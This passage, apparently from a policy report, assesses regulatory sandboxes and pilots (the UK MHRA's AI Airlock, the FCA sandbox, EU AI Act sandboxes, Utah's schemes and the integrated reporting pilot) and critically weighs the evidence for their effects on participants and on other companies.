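4. They set safeguards. Larkfield could rank old applications for jobs that employers have already filled, so that no applicant loses out.
5. The company tests the product under the regulator's supervision.
6. The regulator issues an exit report on the tests, their results and what the two sides learned.
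7. The regulator publishes lessons for other companies, leaving out trade secrets.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) follows much the same procedure in the AI Airlock, its sandbox for medical AI. To enter the pilot, a company had to show the MHRA that its product was novel, could benefit patients and raised a regulatory problem that was ready for testing. In hospital tests, the AI ran alongside doctors, but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients.

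Choosing companies that are ready for a test again creates a selection problem. University of Nottingham researchers who evaluated the Airlock's pilot found that the chosen companies had already thought hard about their regulatory problems. The companies would have expected to do similar testing at some point, and one called it "something we need to do anyway". The sandbox probably helped by bringing the work forward and making it more systematic, but it didn't create the intention to do it.

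Supervision in a sandbox can also be light. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies in the second phase carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves. MHRA staff did not have access to the test data during the pilot. The agency justifies this by saying that it was looking for problems with the rules, not certifying products. That is reasonable, but it means other companies should treat the results as the participants' own findings.

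The Airlock's second phase took about a year from the call for applications to the published report, but testing took only about five months of that. The Airlock's technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing. Longer tests would produce better evidence, but the product might change before the results were published.

Under the EU's AI Act, a sandbox exit report can become public only if both the company and the authority agree. Companies have more reason to agree when their product did well, so public exit reports could give outsiders a flattering picture. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring each national authority to report on its sandbox every year, including incidents and lessons, and to publish the report or a summary. An authority can use that report to describe a common failure without naming the companies involved.

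### What four sandboxes have produced

| Scheme | Participants | What came out of it | Use by other companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Airlock, UK | 11 products completed it, from 91 applications | Reports, case studies and recommendations | No published figure |
| FCA sandbox, UK | 2026 figures give percentages, not a total | A short account of trends among applicants | No published figure |
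| AI Act pilot, Spain | 12 projects, from 44 applications | Guides to complying with the AI Act | No published figure |
| AI learning laboratory, Utah | A handful, each with its own agreement | Lessons for state law | No published figure |

The last column is the same for all four schemes. Their organisers can name the companies they helped, but none appears to have counted the other companies that used the schemes' findings.

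### The AI Airlock

MHRA's AI Airlock pilot ran from spring 2024 to spring 2025. The agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) records that it received 40 applications and accepted five, and that four companies finished. Taking part was free, but MHRA told applicants to pay for their own tests (*AI Airlock pilot cohort*).

One of the four, AutoMedica, makes software that looks up the relevant passages in official clinical guidelines before answering clinicians' questions. The software invented nothing in its answers to 436 medical questions, while a baseline model invented information 23 times. The result is encouraging, but with only 436 questions, the true rate of invented information could still be as high as about 0.7%, at the 95% confidence level. The MHRA recommended that guidance encourage this lookup technique, along with new safety tests in case it makes other errors,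 such as omissions, more common.

Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and tested whether a language model could also judge their quality. The judging model may have the same weaknesses as the one that wrote the reports, and so miss its errors. OncoFlow, whose software supports meetings about cancer treatment, examined how to explain an AI's suggestions to different users. Newton's Tree used 180 reports to monitor AI at two hospitals and found that clinicians at one of them relied on it too much, partly because of tiredness, time pressure and inexperience.

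MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven more products, chosen from 51 applications. They included a note-taking assistant for doctors from Tortus, an NHS tool that summarises hospital stays, and a weight-loss service that talks to its users. Three went through virtual and "real-world" tests, though even the "real-world" tests used past or artificial data. The other four took part only in workshops.

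In the second phase, the MHRA found that people tend to check an AI's output less carefully once they are used to it being right. A human check that works when a product goes on sale may therefore be inadequate a year later. This is probably the Airlock's most useful lesson for companies outside it, since many products, including software like Larkfield's, rely on a person to catch mistakes. The MHRA also found that products built on language models can drift beyond their stated purpose without active controls. For example, a note-taking tool might begin to suggest diagnoses.

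It is less clear what guidance has changed as a result. The second report makes 31 recommendations, some to the MHRA and others to manufacturers and the bodies that certify devices. But MHRA's *AI Airlock*, the programme's web page, states that the reports are not formal guidance.

The closest thing to a change is July 2026 guidance on software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) reports that such software does not count as a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. The Airlock had examined almost exactly this boundary with Tortus, and its report came out the month before the guidance. That suggests some influence, but doctors were already using these tools, and the MHRA might well have had to settle the question without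 a sandbox. A draft of the guidance that cited the Tortus tests would be much better evidence of influence.

The Airlock's findings also went to a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, which the MHRA had set up in 2025. The commission called for clearer definitions of when software is a medical device and better ways to approve updates, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Airlock had studied both subjects. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations.

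If the commission's recommendations become law, the Airlock could affect every manufacturer, including those unaware of it. But it would be hard to establish how much the Airlock had contributed, because the commission drew on many other sources, and 73% of respondents to its research already thought the existing framework was not good enough to ensure safety and performance.

The two evaluations relied mostly on the views of people connected with the programme. The Nottingham team interviewed 25 of them, some more than once. The research agency Woodnewton, which evaluated the second phase, found that participants were pleased with the discussions but wanted them to lead to clearer guidance for the whole sector. One participant said that "the real value" would come only when that happened.

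A third phase opened in October 2026, followed in November by a related sandbox for mental health products. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists funding for the Airlock of £1.2 million a year until 2029, which should be enough to find out what companies outside the programme do. The MHRA could start with the companies behind the 79 applications it turned down in the first two phases. They are a better comparison than manufacturers in general because they also wanted to join, although the MHRA chose the companies that seemed most ready. It could ask both accepted and rejected companies, for example, whether they now monitor how carefully clinicians check the AI's output, and when they began.

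### The FCA's sandbox and AI testing

The FCA's sandbox is for financial products of all kinds, but AI is now the most common technology among applicants. The FCA (2026) reported in November that 37% of applications to its sandbox and a related advice service involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. Of the firms that used these services, 92% were first-time users, and about 70% of sandbox applications came from firms no more than two years old.

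The FCA takes the 92% as a sign of continued demand from new innovators, and it does show that the same few firms are not filling the places. But a young firm is almost certain to be a first-time user, and an application doesn't show whether the firm has learned from earlier participants. The share involving AI could also have risen just because more start-ups use AI. The FCA could check whether its published lessons are spreading by asking applicants which ones they had already applied.

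Since 2025 the FCA has also run AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI systems that are close to release, with advice from the regulator. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, which are much larger than the sandbox's typical applicants. Another scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms computing power and data for earlier-stage experiments. A bank's experience with millions of customers may not help a start-up much, so it would be useful for the FCA to publish separate lessons from each scheme.

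The FCA has already found one way to make a sandbox more useful to outsiders, by recruiting a group of firms with the same problem. In a recent group, firms planning to issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, tested how the FCA's proposed requirements would work in practice. They were therefore testing draft rules as well as products. If several firms get stuck on the same requirement, the regulator has a better reason to change it than if one firm complains. Participants in the Airlock's pilot suggested a similar approach, in which all the companies would work on one technology or a few closely related problems.

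The FCA also tracks past participants. It found that around 71% were still active in September 2026, but that figure has no comparison group and doesn't cover the firms' competitors.

### Article 57 and Spain's early start

Article 57 of the AI Act obliges member states to set up sandboxes, originally by 2 August 2026. A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027, as *MARLA* explains. The first annual report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that waits until the deadline may have nothing to publish until August 2028.

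The sandboxes are mainly for companies that plan to sell high-risk systems, a category that includes software for filtering job applicants. A company leaves with an exit report, and the bodies that later assess its product must take this report into account favourably. A company that has followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it did in the sandbox, but people harmed by the test can still sue.

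Spain invited applications for a pilot in December 2024, before the deadline. It chose 12 of the 44 projects that applied and opened the testing environment in April 2025. The projects included credit scoring, facial recognition and a program that checks job applications against an employer's requirements. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the selection score.

Spain also planned from the start to publish technical guides and a report on best practice from the pilot. Its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, released 16 guides in December 2025. A guide is easier for an outsider to use than a dozen exit reports, but the agency would have needed to explain the Act to companies even without the sandbox. One participant in the UK Airlock complained that regulators tend to "paraphrase law in all their guidance". The sandbox contributed to a guide if the guide answers a question that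 one of the 12 projects raised, such as how often a hiring program needs a new bias test.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects other countries that set up sandboxes to have problems with capacity, coordination and attracting companies.

Capacity is a problem because a sandbox takes a lot of time from people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. If the UK Airlock continues to take seven products a year, its budget works out at about £170,000 for each. That may be good value if hundreds of companies use the lessons, but it's expensive if only the participants benefit.

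Coordination matters because 27 countries will be interpreting the same law. If the Spanish authority told Larkfield that it needed a bias test every month, and the Irish authority told a competitor that once a year was enough, companies would have a reason to choose the easier sandbox, which Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. Conflicting advice would also make the published lessons less useful, since a company outside both sandboxes would not know which to follow. The Act makes the European Commission responsible for setting common rules, but in mid-2025 countries were designing their sandboxes without them. The postponement at least gives the Commission more time.

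Regulators within one country can disagree. A sandbox for hiring software involves data protection and equality law as well as the AI Act, and joining it doesn't stop the other authorities from enforcing their rules. Spain brought its data protection and medicines agencies into its sandbox pilot, which should reduce the risk of contradictory advice.

A company may get less from a sandbox than it hopes. It has to show the authority its weaknesses and perhaps its trade secrets, and it leaves without a certificate that its product complies. By contrast, a product that follows an official technical standard, once one exists, is legally presumed to comply. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large companies with good lawyers may therefore skip the sandbox. Small companies have fewer alternatives, and the Act gives them priority and free access.

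The Airlock's applicants fit this pattern. In its second phase, 76% of applications came from micro and small enterprises and only 8% from large ones. In Australia's pilot of AI principles, by contrast, most participants were large companies. A sandbox may therefore be a better source of lessons for small companies, if the organiser can publish what it learns. Spain promised to keep participants' business secrets confidential permanently, which makes it easier to recruit companies but harder to explain to others what went wrong.

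### Whether sandboxes are a route to deregulation

Critics worry that a sandbox lets favoured companies escape rules that protect the public, or makes an unproven product look officially approved. Supporters reply that some rules were written for older products, and that a small supervised test is safer than a large unsupervised launch. Much depends on whether the sandbox can waive rules or only give advice.

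The Airlock gives participants advice, but they remain subject to medical device law, and being selected does not mean their product is approved. The FCA can waive some of its own rules for a test. Utah goes further by making regulatory relief part of its offer. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 set up an AI learning laboratory, where a company can negotiate an agreement that reduces penalties or gives it time to correct a violation before the state acts. The first such agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

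Researchers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act allows authorities to suspend legal duties for sandbox participants. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* suggests that authorities may temporarily excuse participants from some duties, such as keeping certain records. Ahern thinks the law continues to apply in full, apart from a narrow exception for using personal data in some public-interest projects. Ahern's reading seems better, because the Act protects participants from fines, which would hardly be necessary if their duties were suspended. The other paper also describes its reading as provisional.

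Waivers are most justified where a rule blocks a product for a reason unrelated to its risks, and nobody can find out whether the product is safe without trying it. Ahern also sees more reason for them where a government is still working out new rules. The AI Act was written specifically for AI, so the main task is to find out how to apply it. But waivers remove some protection from people who take part in the test, and competitors must still obey a rule that the company with the waiver can ignore.

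Utah has added rules for AI companies as well as relaxing them for participants in its laboratory. In 2025, less than a year after the laboratory opened, the state passed a law requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricting the sale of users' data. The state's AI office had been studying the subject, and its work contributed to the law. Every company offering such a chatbot in Utah now has to comply, whether or not it took part in the laboratory. However, the law came too early to owe much to test results, and new duties for the industry do not show that the relief for participants was safe.

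An advisory sandbox can still lead to looser rules if participants persuade the regulator that a requirement is unnecessary. The Airlock recommended legal provisions for plans that let a manufacturer agree future changes to a product in advance, without a full assessment of each one. Such plans might shorten the time a faulty version stays in use, though a critic could call them deregulation. DeepX AI, which makes software for skin conditions, wanted to know whether a plan would let it correct poor performance on darker skin as soon as monitoring revealed it.

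Both sides have a point, because the effect of a plan depends on its details. A plan that allows only specified corrections, requires tests on every group of patients and lets the manufacturer restore the old version could make patients safer. A plan that covers "improvements" in general would let the manufacturer change almost anything. The MHRA recommends that guidance cover the scope of changes, the criteria for accepting them and how to reverse them.

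An organiser can make this dispute easier to judge by publishing, before a test starts, which rules it has relaxed, how many people the test may affect and when the normal rules resume. Afterwards it should report any harm, and list the rule changes participants requested and those it adopted.

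## Measuring what the UK financial sandbox did for participants and competitors

No AI sandbox has published a figure for its effect on other companies, so the best evidence comes from the FCA's sandbox for financial products, which admitted its first firms in 2016. Two teams of economists studied its first five groups of firms and disagreed about whether joining had helped the participants. One team also found signs that other companies benefited.

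Both teams mainly measured how much money start-ups raised from investors, but an organiser could use either method to measure other outcomes, such as how often companies test for bias.

### Comparing early entrants with later ones

The FCA admitted firms to the sandbox in five groups, in November 2016, June and December 2017, July 2018 and April 2019. A staggered-entry design compares earlier entrants with firms that entered later. A firm that entered in 2018 is a fairer comparison for a 2016 entrant than a firm that never applied, because it also chose to apply and satisfied the FCA. If funding rises among the 2016 entrants but not yet among the firms still to enter, the sandbox probably contributed to the rise.

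Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, applied it to 56 firms, using quarterly data from 2014 to mid-2019. They started with 118 firms and excluded those that belonged to large groups such as HSBC or lacked the necessary data.

In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money. Entering the sandbox increased that by 3.1 percentage points, to 9.2%, according to the team's research summary on the economics website VoxEU. This is the source of the often-quoted 50% increase. If quarters were independent, a firm's chance of raising money at least once in a year would rise from about 22% to 32%.

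The amount raised went up by about 15%, which Cornelli and colleagues put at $700,000. They got almost the same result when they compared 54 of the firms with 158 others that never entered the sandbox but were similar in age, location, industry, business status and the sex of the chief executive. Other ways of choosing similar firms gave much smaller but still statistically significant increases of roughly 3% to 6%.

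The 15% figure is hard to interpret because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and a 15% increase on zero is still zero. To keep those quarters in the analysis, Cornelli and colleagues added 1 to every amount before taking its logarithm. This is common, but it makes the result depend on the unit of money. When a start-up goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the logarithm rises by 0.7 if the unit is a million dollars and by 13.8 if the unit is one dollar. The effect on the chance of raising any money does not depend on the unit, so it is the safer of the two results.

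*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, the final version of the study, came out in 2024 and added findings that firms which entered the sandbox were more likely to survive and obtained more patents. On its *10 Year Anniversary* page, the FCA reports the funding results as sandbox firms being "50% more likely to raise funding than their peers". A reader could easily miss that the 50% is an increase in a small quarterly chance of raising funding, and that the "peers" in the main analysis were firms that entered the sandbox later.

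The design assumes that without the sandbox, funding would have changed in the same way for early and late entrants. Cornelli and colleagues could only partly check this. They found that the groups were alike in most respects and that firms about to enter were not already raising more than firms that entered later. But a start-up may apply just when it is ready to look for investors, in which case its funding would have risen anyway.

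The method also compares later entrants with firms already in the sandbox. If the early firms' boost is fading by then, this comparison overstates the sandbox's effect on later entrants. Comparing entrants with firms that never entered is less prone to this bias.

### Help from the regulator or a stamp of approval

The reason the firms attracted investment matters a great deal to an organiser of an AI pilot. The FCA's advice may have made the firms better at following the rules, or investors may have trusted them more because the FCA had accepted them into the sandbox.

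There is some evidence that the sandbox helped firms both through the regulator's advice and by reassuring investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, which suggests that the advice helped the others. Young firms, about which investors know least, gained more than older ones. After entering the sandbox, firms also attracted more first-time investors, and a larger share of their investors came from the United States. One would expect these investors to rely most on a regulator's judgement.

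The timing also suggests that investors treated admission to the sandbox as a stamp of approval. The effect on funding was strongest in the first few quarters and disappeared after about two years. When Cornelli and colleagues left out the first year after entry, the estimated increase fell to about 4% and was no longer statistically significant. Sandbox tests last six months, so much of the money arrived before firms could have shown investors what they had learned, let alone changed their practice because of it.

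### Comparing participants with similar start-ups

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) asked separately whether sandbox companies were stronger than similar outsiders and whether they became stronger after entering. They paired each sandbox company with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. They tracked company size in 46 pairs and fundraising in 38, for up to three years before and after entry.

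Their first regression was:

Y(i, t) = α + β × EverAdmitted(i) + γ × AfterEntry(i, t) + τ × Z(i, t) + δ(industry) + δ(period) + ε(i, t)

Y is an outcome for company i in period t, such as its number of employees. EverAdmitted is 1 for a sandbox company and 0 for its match. AfterEntry is 1 once a sandbox company has entered, and 0 otherwise. Z holds the company's age and whether it is based in London. The two δ terms allow for differences between industries and between periods, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

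Other things being equal, a matched company scores α, and a sandbox company scores α + β before it enters and α + β + γ afterwards. So β measures selection, including the FCA's choice among applicants, and γ measures the sandbox's effect on participants.

The simple averages already suggest the result:

| Outcome | Matched companies | Sandbox companies before entry | Sandbox companies after entry |
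| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share raising money in a given quarter | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Liabilities | £0.9 million | £3.0 million | £3.5 million |
| Assets | £4.4 million | £2.2 million | £3.6 million |

In the regressions, sandbox companies had significantly more employees and liabilities than the companies they were matched with and were more likely to raise money, but did not have significantly more assets. None of the changes after they entered the sandbox was significant. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mattered more for picking out good companies than for improving them.

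The evidence that participants were stronger before they entered is weaker than this suggests. It rests mostly on the number of employees, since larger debts don't clearly indicate strength. The fundraising gap was significant only when the team left AfterEntry out of the equation, so that β covered the periods both before and after entry.

The matched companies were also unusually successful. They came from a database that lists only companies with signs of high growth, such as having received investment, and fewer than half of the sandbox companies were in it. A comparison with ordinary start-ups might therefore have shown a larger head start for the sandbox companies.

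Hellmann and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only sandbox companies, comparing those that had entered with those that had not yet entered, a design close to the first team's. In this comparison, the number of employees rose by nearly half after entry, but the increase was significant only at the looser 10% level. The chance of raising money barely changed.

### Why the two results differ

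| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main comparison | Firms that entered later | Similar start-ups that never entered |
| Sandbox firms in the main funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Starting point for measuring change | Each firm's own average | The average sandbox company before entry |
| Period after entry | Up to mid-2019 | Up to three years |
| Age and location | The effect of entry can vary with them | Held constant |
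| Change in the quarterly chance of raising money | +3.1 points | −1.4 points, not significant |

Hellmann and colleagues found no evidence of a benefit, but they studied too few companies to rule out one of the size that Cornelli and colleagues reported. The Hellmann estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 6. Cornelli and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 points is well inside that range.

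Their method also makes a benefit harder to detect, because start-ups vary widely in how much they raise and it removes less of that variation. Cornelli and colleagues removed much of it by comparing each firm with its own past. The longer follow-up could also hide a benefit, because averaging over three years would dilute a boost that lasts only a year or so.

Hellmann and colleagues point to the treatment of company characteristics. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. The headline figure from such a regression is the effect on a firm for which all these variables are zero, unless the researchers first subtract each variable's average. Cornelli and colleagues do not mention doing so. If they did not, their 15% is the effect on a brand-new firm outside London with a female chief executive. Four fifths of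 the firms had a male chief executive and about half were in London, so the 15% may not describe the typical participant.

The two teams' data also differ on how often sandbox companies raised money, at 17.4% of quarters in one study and 6.1% in the other. The choice of companies and years must explain part of the gap, but Cornelli and colleagues also had to drop over 100 deals with no date or amount. If their database recorded deals more completely once a start-up had appeared on the FCA's public list, funding would seem to rise after sandbox entry even if it had not.

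Taken together, the studies make a modest, short-lived boost to fundraising fairly likely.

### Whether other companies gained

Hellmann and colleagues also looked for spread, by asking whether more start-ups appeared or raised money in an industry after one of its companies had entered the sandbox. Their second regression was:

Y(j, q + n) = α + β × Sandbox(j, q) + δ(j) + δ(q) + ε(j, q + n)

Sandbox is the number of companies from industry j that entered the sandbox in quarter q. Y is the outcome in that industry n quarters later, excluding the sandbox companies. The δ terms remove lasting differences between industries and anything that affected all industries in the same quarter. The data run from 2015 to 2020 and cover 23 industries for new companies and 18 for fundraising.

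| Quarters after a sandbox entry | Approximate change in new companies | Approximate change in companies raising money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +2% | +3% |
| 1 | +4% | −1% |
| 2 | +10% (significant at the 1% level) | +4% |
| 3 | +6% (significant at the 10% level) | 0% |
| 4 | +4% | +4% (significant at the 5% level) |

Hellmann and colleagues think competitors may imitate the regulatory part of a product. Their example is a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform then knew that the regulator would probably accept this method. Such a precedent is very easy to copy, and organisers of AI pilots hope to create precedents of this kind.

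But the team tested many time lags, as well as the four quarters before each entry, which makes nine estimates for each outcome and 18 in all. Even if sandbox entries had no effect, about one in 20 estimates would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Under a strict correction for 18 estimates, a result is significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.3% of the time. The rise in new companies after two quarters meets that threshold, at about 0.1%, but the rise in fundraising after four quarters does not, at about 2%.

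The pattern for new companies is also more believable because it builds up and then fades, while the fundraising figures are erratic. But with only 23 industries, standard methods tend to overstate how certain a result is.

The harder problem is that the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow. Suppose a change in the law makes a new kind of payment service possible. Some of the first start-ups to offer it apply to the sandbox, and more start-ups follow six months later. The regression would show sandbox entry followed by a rise in new companies that would have happened anyway. None of the estimates for the quarters before entry was significant, so these industries do not seem to have been booming already, but that doesn't rule out a boom that founders or the FCA saw coming.

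The industry categories are also very broad. Of the 46 sandbox companies in the size analysis, 20 belonged to two categories, computer programming and "other information technology" services, so a new company in the same category as a sandbox firm might make video games. The categories in the study of new companies were 5% of all those in the database but contained 51% of its high-growth companies. An increase in such a broad category is weak evidence that a participant's direct competitors did anything differently.

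Finally, the increase came early. Most sandbox tests would only just have finished after two quarters, so new founders were probably not acting on the results. They may instead have noticed that the FCA was open to a type of product, which is a kind of spread but doesn't teach anyone how to make the product safer.

Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the industry is "the real beneficiary" of the sandbox, but 23 broad categories are not enough to establish this. The FCA could test the idea better by using its own records to check whether new companies also appeared in an industry after it rejected an applicant from that industry. If they appeared as often as after an acceptance, the industry was probably growing anyway.

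The two teams' results are also related, because Cornelli and colleagues assume that one firm's entry doesn't affect another's funding. Their method underestimates the benefit to participants if entry also helped the comparison firms, and overestimates it if participants took investors away from those firms. Allen (2025) raises the second possibility in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, writing that firms outside a sandbox may find it harder to innovate because the regulator has picked winners. Cornelli and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because UK venture capital investment was about £3.8 billion in 2016 and most of these firms were small.

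### What nobody has measured

Neither study measured whether companies worked more safely or responsibly, which is the outcome of interest for AI guidance. A start-up can raise money, hire staff and register patents without treating its customers any better. More new companies may mean more choice, or more firms selling a risky product.

Allen, a law professor who has long been critical of sandboxes, reviewed ten years of evidence on them. She found that the independent studies measured benefits to participants, such as funding and patents, but could not show whether sandboxes had improved regulation or helped anyone else. *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026), a fact sheet from the American campaign group Public Citizen, still describes the evidence as scant. Cornelli and colleagues themselves warned that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

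The nearest thing to evidence that the FCA's sandbox improved practice is one firm's account. The firm told the FCA that continuous dialogue during its test had led it to develop more rigorous policies and processes than it otherwise would have. An AI pilot would be meant to produce this kind of change, but the firm was reporting on itself to its own regulator.

Research on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms is less encouraging. According to Allen, the legal scholar Doug Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities or had already seriously harmed consumers. They also kept using the special arrangements long after platforms had supposedly left the sandbox. However, Sarro studied how regulators behaved and did not compare participants with other platforms.

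One sandbox outside finance does count harm to consumers. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court began to let selected companies offer legal services in ways that its rules would normally forbid, for example with owners who are not lawyers. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, report that by January 2024 the companies had provided 76,216 services and clients had made 14 complaints. Nine of these concerned one of the harms the sandbox watches for, such as a wrong legal result, which is one for every 8,468 services. Three audits of service quality found no serious harm. (The evaluation also gives an overall rate of one complaint in 4,011 services, but 14 complaints would be one in 5,444.)

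These numbers are low, but nobody knows whether they are lower than usual, because no equivalent figures exist for traditional legal services. Clients also cannot complain about harm they have not noticed. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common service for much of the first 18 months, and a badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client has died. Lawyers, their employees or software with a lawyer's involvement provided about four fifths of the services, so little can be learned from the figures about the more unusual ones. Cornett and colleagues call the data on quality extremely limited.

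No published study appears to have compared sandbox participants' compliance or customer complaints with those of similar firms, or measured how participants' competitors treat customers. The staggered-entry design could provide the comparison with similar firms. A regulator that admits AI companies in groups could ask every accepted company for dated records of its bias tests, including companies that enter the sandbox a year later. If testing increases in each group soon after it enters, and not before, the sandbox is a likely cause.

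The obstacle is the small number of participants. Cornelli and colleagues had 56 financial firms to study from five groups, and only 11 products have completed the AI Airlock. A single AI sandbox would take many years to reach a useful sample. EU countries could reach one much sooner if they collected the same records at the same points in all their new sandboxes and pooled them.

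## Judging the pilots of general sustainability reporting

AI pilots are too recent to show whether an industry follows its early adopters over decades. Sustainability reporting, in which companies describe their effects on people and the environment, has a much longer history. Companies tested the first guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) in 1999. From 2011 to 2014, companies piloted integrated reporting, which combines financial and other information in one report.

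### The integrated reporting pilot

The International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC), a coalition of companies, investors, regulators, accountants and campaign groups, wanted companies to explain how they create value over time. Its framework covers six kinds of "capital", including money, staff and natural resources, and how they affect one another. A bank might describe how it trains its staff, whether the training makes customers more loyal, and how that loyalty affects long-term profits.

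The IIRC's *New research on Integrated Reporting* describes the pilot as a network of 140 businesses and investors from 26 countries. The participants helped the IIRC develop and test the framework, which it published in December 2013. In September 2014 the IIRC announced that the testing phase was over and launched a Business Network for organisations committed to using the framework. Participants could therefore influence the text for most of the pilot, and then had some months to try the final version.

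In 2014 the IIRC and Black Sun, a consultancy that advises companies on their reports, surveyed the businesses in the pilot. Sixty-six organisations replied, and 29 of them volunteered for a telephone interview. According to the IIRC's *Realizing the benefits*, 91% had seen an effect on their engagement with outsiders, and 79% reported better decision making.

The 91% includes organisations that saw only a slight effect. Among respondents that had already published an integrated report, 56% saw a moderate or significant effect, compared with 19% of those that had not. Since 60% of respondents had published one, about 41% of all respondents saw a moderate or significant effect. In its press release, the IIRC also called the effect "positive", a word the full report doesn't use for the 91%.

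### Why the survey can't establish an effect

The participants joined because they were already interested in integrated reporting. The IIRC acknowledges that the participants were probably more positive about it than a random group of organisations.

The people who replied were also judging their own work, since 62% of them were in charge of their organisation's report. Some organisations said their reporting costs had risen, by up to half in some cases, and all of these considered the money well spent. A manager who had persuaded the board to pay for a new kind of report would have found it awkward to say it wasn't worth the money.

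Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without integrated reporting. Many found it hard to separate its effect from that of their other work with outsiders, and most could not tell whether it had changed their cost of capital.

In the survey, 82% of organisations that had published an integrated report had changed the performance information they used to manage themselves, against 62% of those still working on their first. But the organisations that published first may have been the keenest. The groups were also small, with about 40 organisations in one and 26 in the other, so the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

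The interviews are more useful than the percentages because they include events that an outsider could check. One mining company set up a three-person department to account for non-financial matters. A South American consumer products company cut the number of indicators it reported and began using the rest in staff appraisals and pay. One financial company started asking its clients for more non-financial information, a hint that the practice may have been spreading.

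### Two long studies of single participants

In *Integrated Reporting and the experience of the Pilot Programme*, Piedepalumbo, Evangelista and colleagues (2024) studied ten years of integrated reporting at Eni, an Italian oil and gas company that took part in the pilot. They interviewed managers and analysed the company's annual reports. They conclude that the pilot helped Eni develop a fuller view of how it creates value, and that starting early prepared the company for the EU's later directive on non-financial reporting. Eni's reasons for integrated reporting also changed over the decade, so an organiser who asks about motives only on the application form would miss the later ones.

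Ten years is long enough to see whether a practice lasts, and old annual reports are more reliable than managers' memories. But Eni might have developed the same view without the pilot, particularly once the EU directive was coming. A similar company outside the pilot would make a useful comparison. Two obvious Italian candidates, the energy companies Enel and Snam, were also in the pilot, so they can't serve this purpose.

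In *Integrated Reporting is like God*, Gibassier, Rodrigue and Arjalies (2018) drew on seven years of research to follow a multinational in the pilot from its decision to join until its first integrated report. They observed the company at work as well as interviewing its staff, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best side. But like the Eni study, theirs covers only one volunteer company.

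### South Africa, Japan and everyone else

The best source on uptake beyond the participants is a worldwide database of integrated reports from 2017. In *Evidence that the 'momentum phase' is taking off*, Gibassier, Adams and Jerome found that more than 85% of known reporters were in 21 countries, and that South Africa and Japan produced 43% of the reports. France's accounting standard-setter sponsored the study, according to IAS Plus' *Study into the uptake of integrated reporting* (2019).

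The pilot had little influence on South Africa's reports, because the country's stock exchange acted first. From June 2010, companies listed in Johannesburg had to produce an integrated report, according to The Accountant. The exchange had written this requirement into its listing rules by adopting King III, a code of corporate governance. African Capital Markets News' *SA listed companies have to integrate sustainability reports* noted at the time that there were still no set standards for such reports, so the rule came before the guidance.

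The rule was fairly lenient because a company could "apply or explain", either producing the report or giving a reason for not doing so. The most common reason, according to FM Magazine's *South African companies line up to IR challenge*, was that the company planned to produce one in future years. Even so, the rule made every listed company consider whether to report, including those that would never have volunteered. South Africa has kept a similar approach. Kleitman (2026) explains in *King V* that listed companies must now disclose how far they comply with the whole of the latest code, although only parts of it are mandatory.

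Japan is a better case for voluntary spread. KPMG Japan's *Survey of Integrated Reports in Japan 2016* (2017) covered 279 reports that companies had described as integrated. Only a few Japanese organisations, such as the drug company Takeda, appear among the pilot participants that the IIRC thanked for helping with its 2014 research. Integrated reporting has also lasted in Japan. KPMG Japan's *Survey of Corporate Reports in Japan 2025* (2026) still has a section on it.

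The growth in Japan is what we would expect if the practice had spread successfully from the pilot, but Japanese companies had other reasons to follow. *Integrated Report of Our Domestic Companies* (2025), an account from a company that took up the practice only in 2024, attributes the growth to Japan's Corporate Governance Code and to investors' interest in environmental and social matters. The pilot may have supplied a format that the code and investors then encouraged.

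Evidence from the United States suggests that well-known early adopters are not enough to change industry practice. Microsoft, PepsiCo and Clorox were all in the pilot, yet Gibassier, Adams and Jerome found only 25 American integrated reports from 2017, and there were 29 by 2019.

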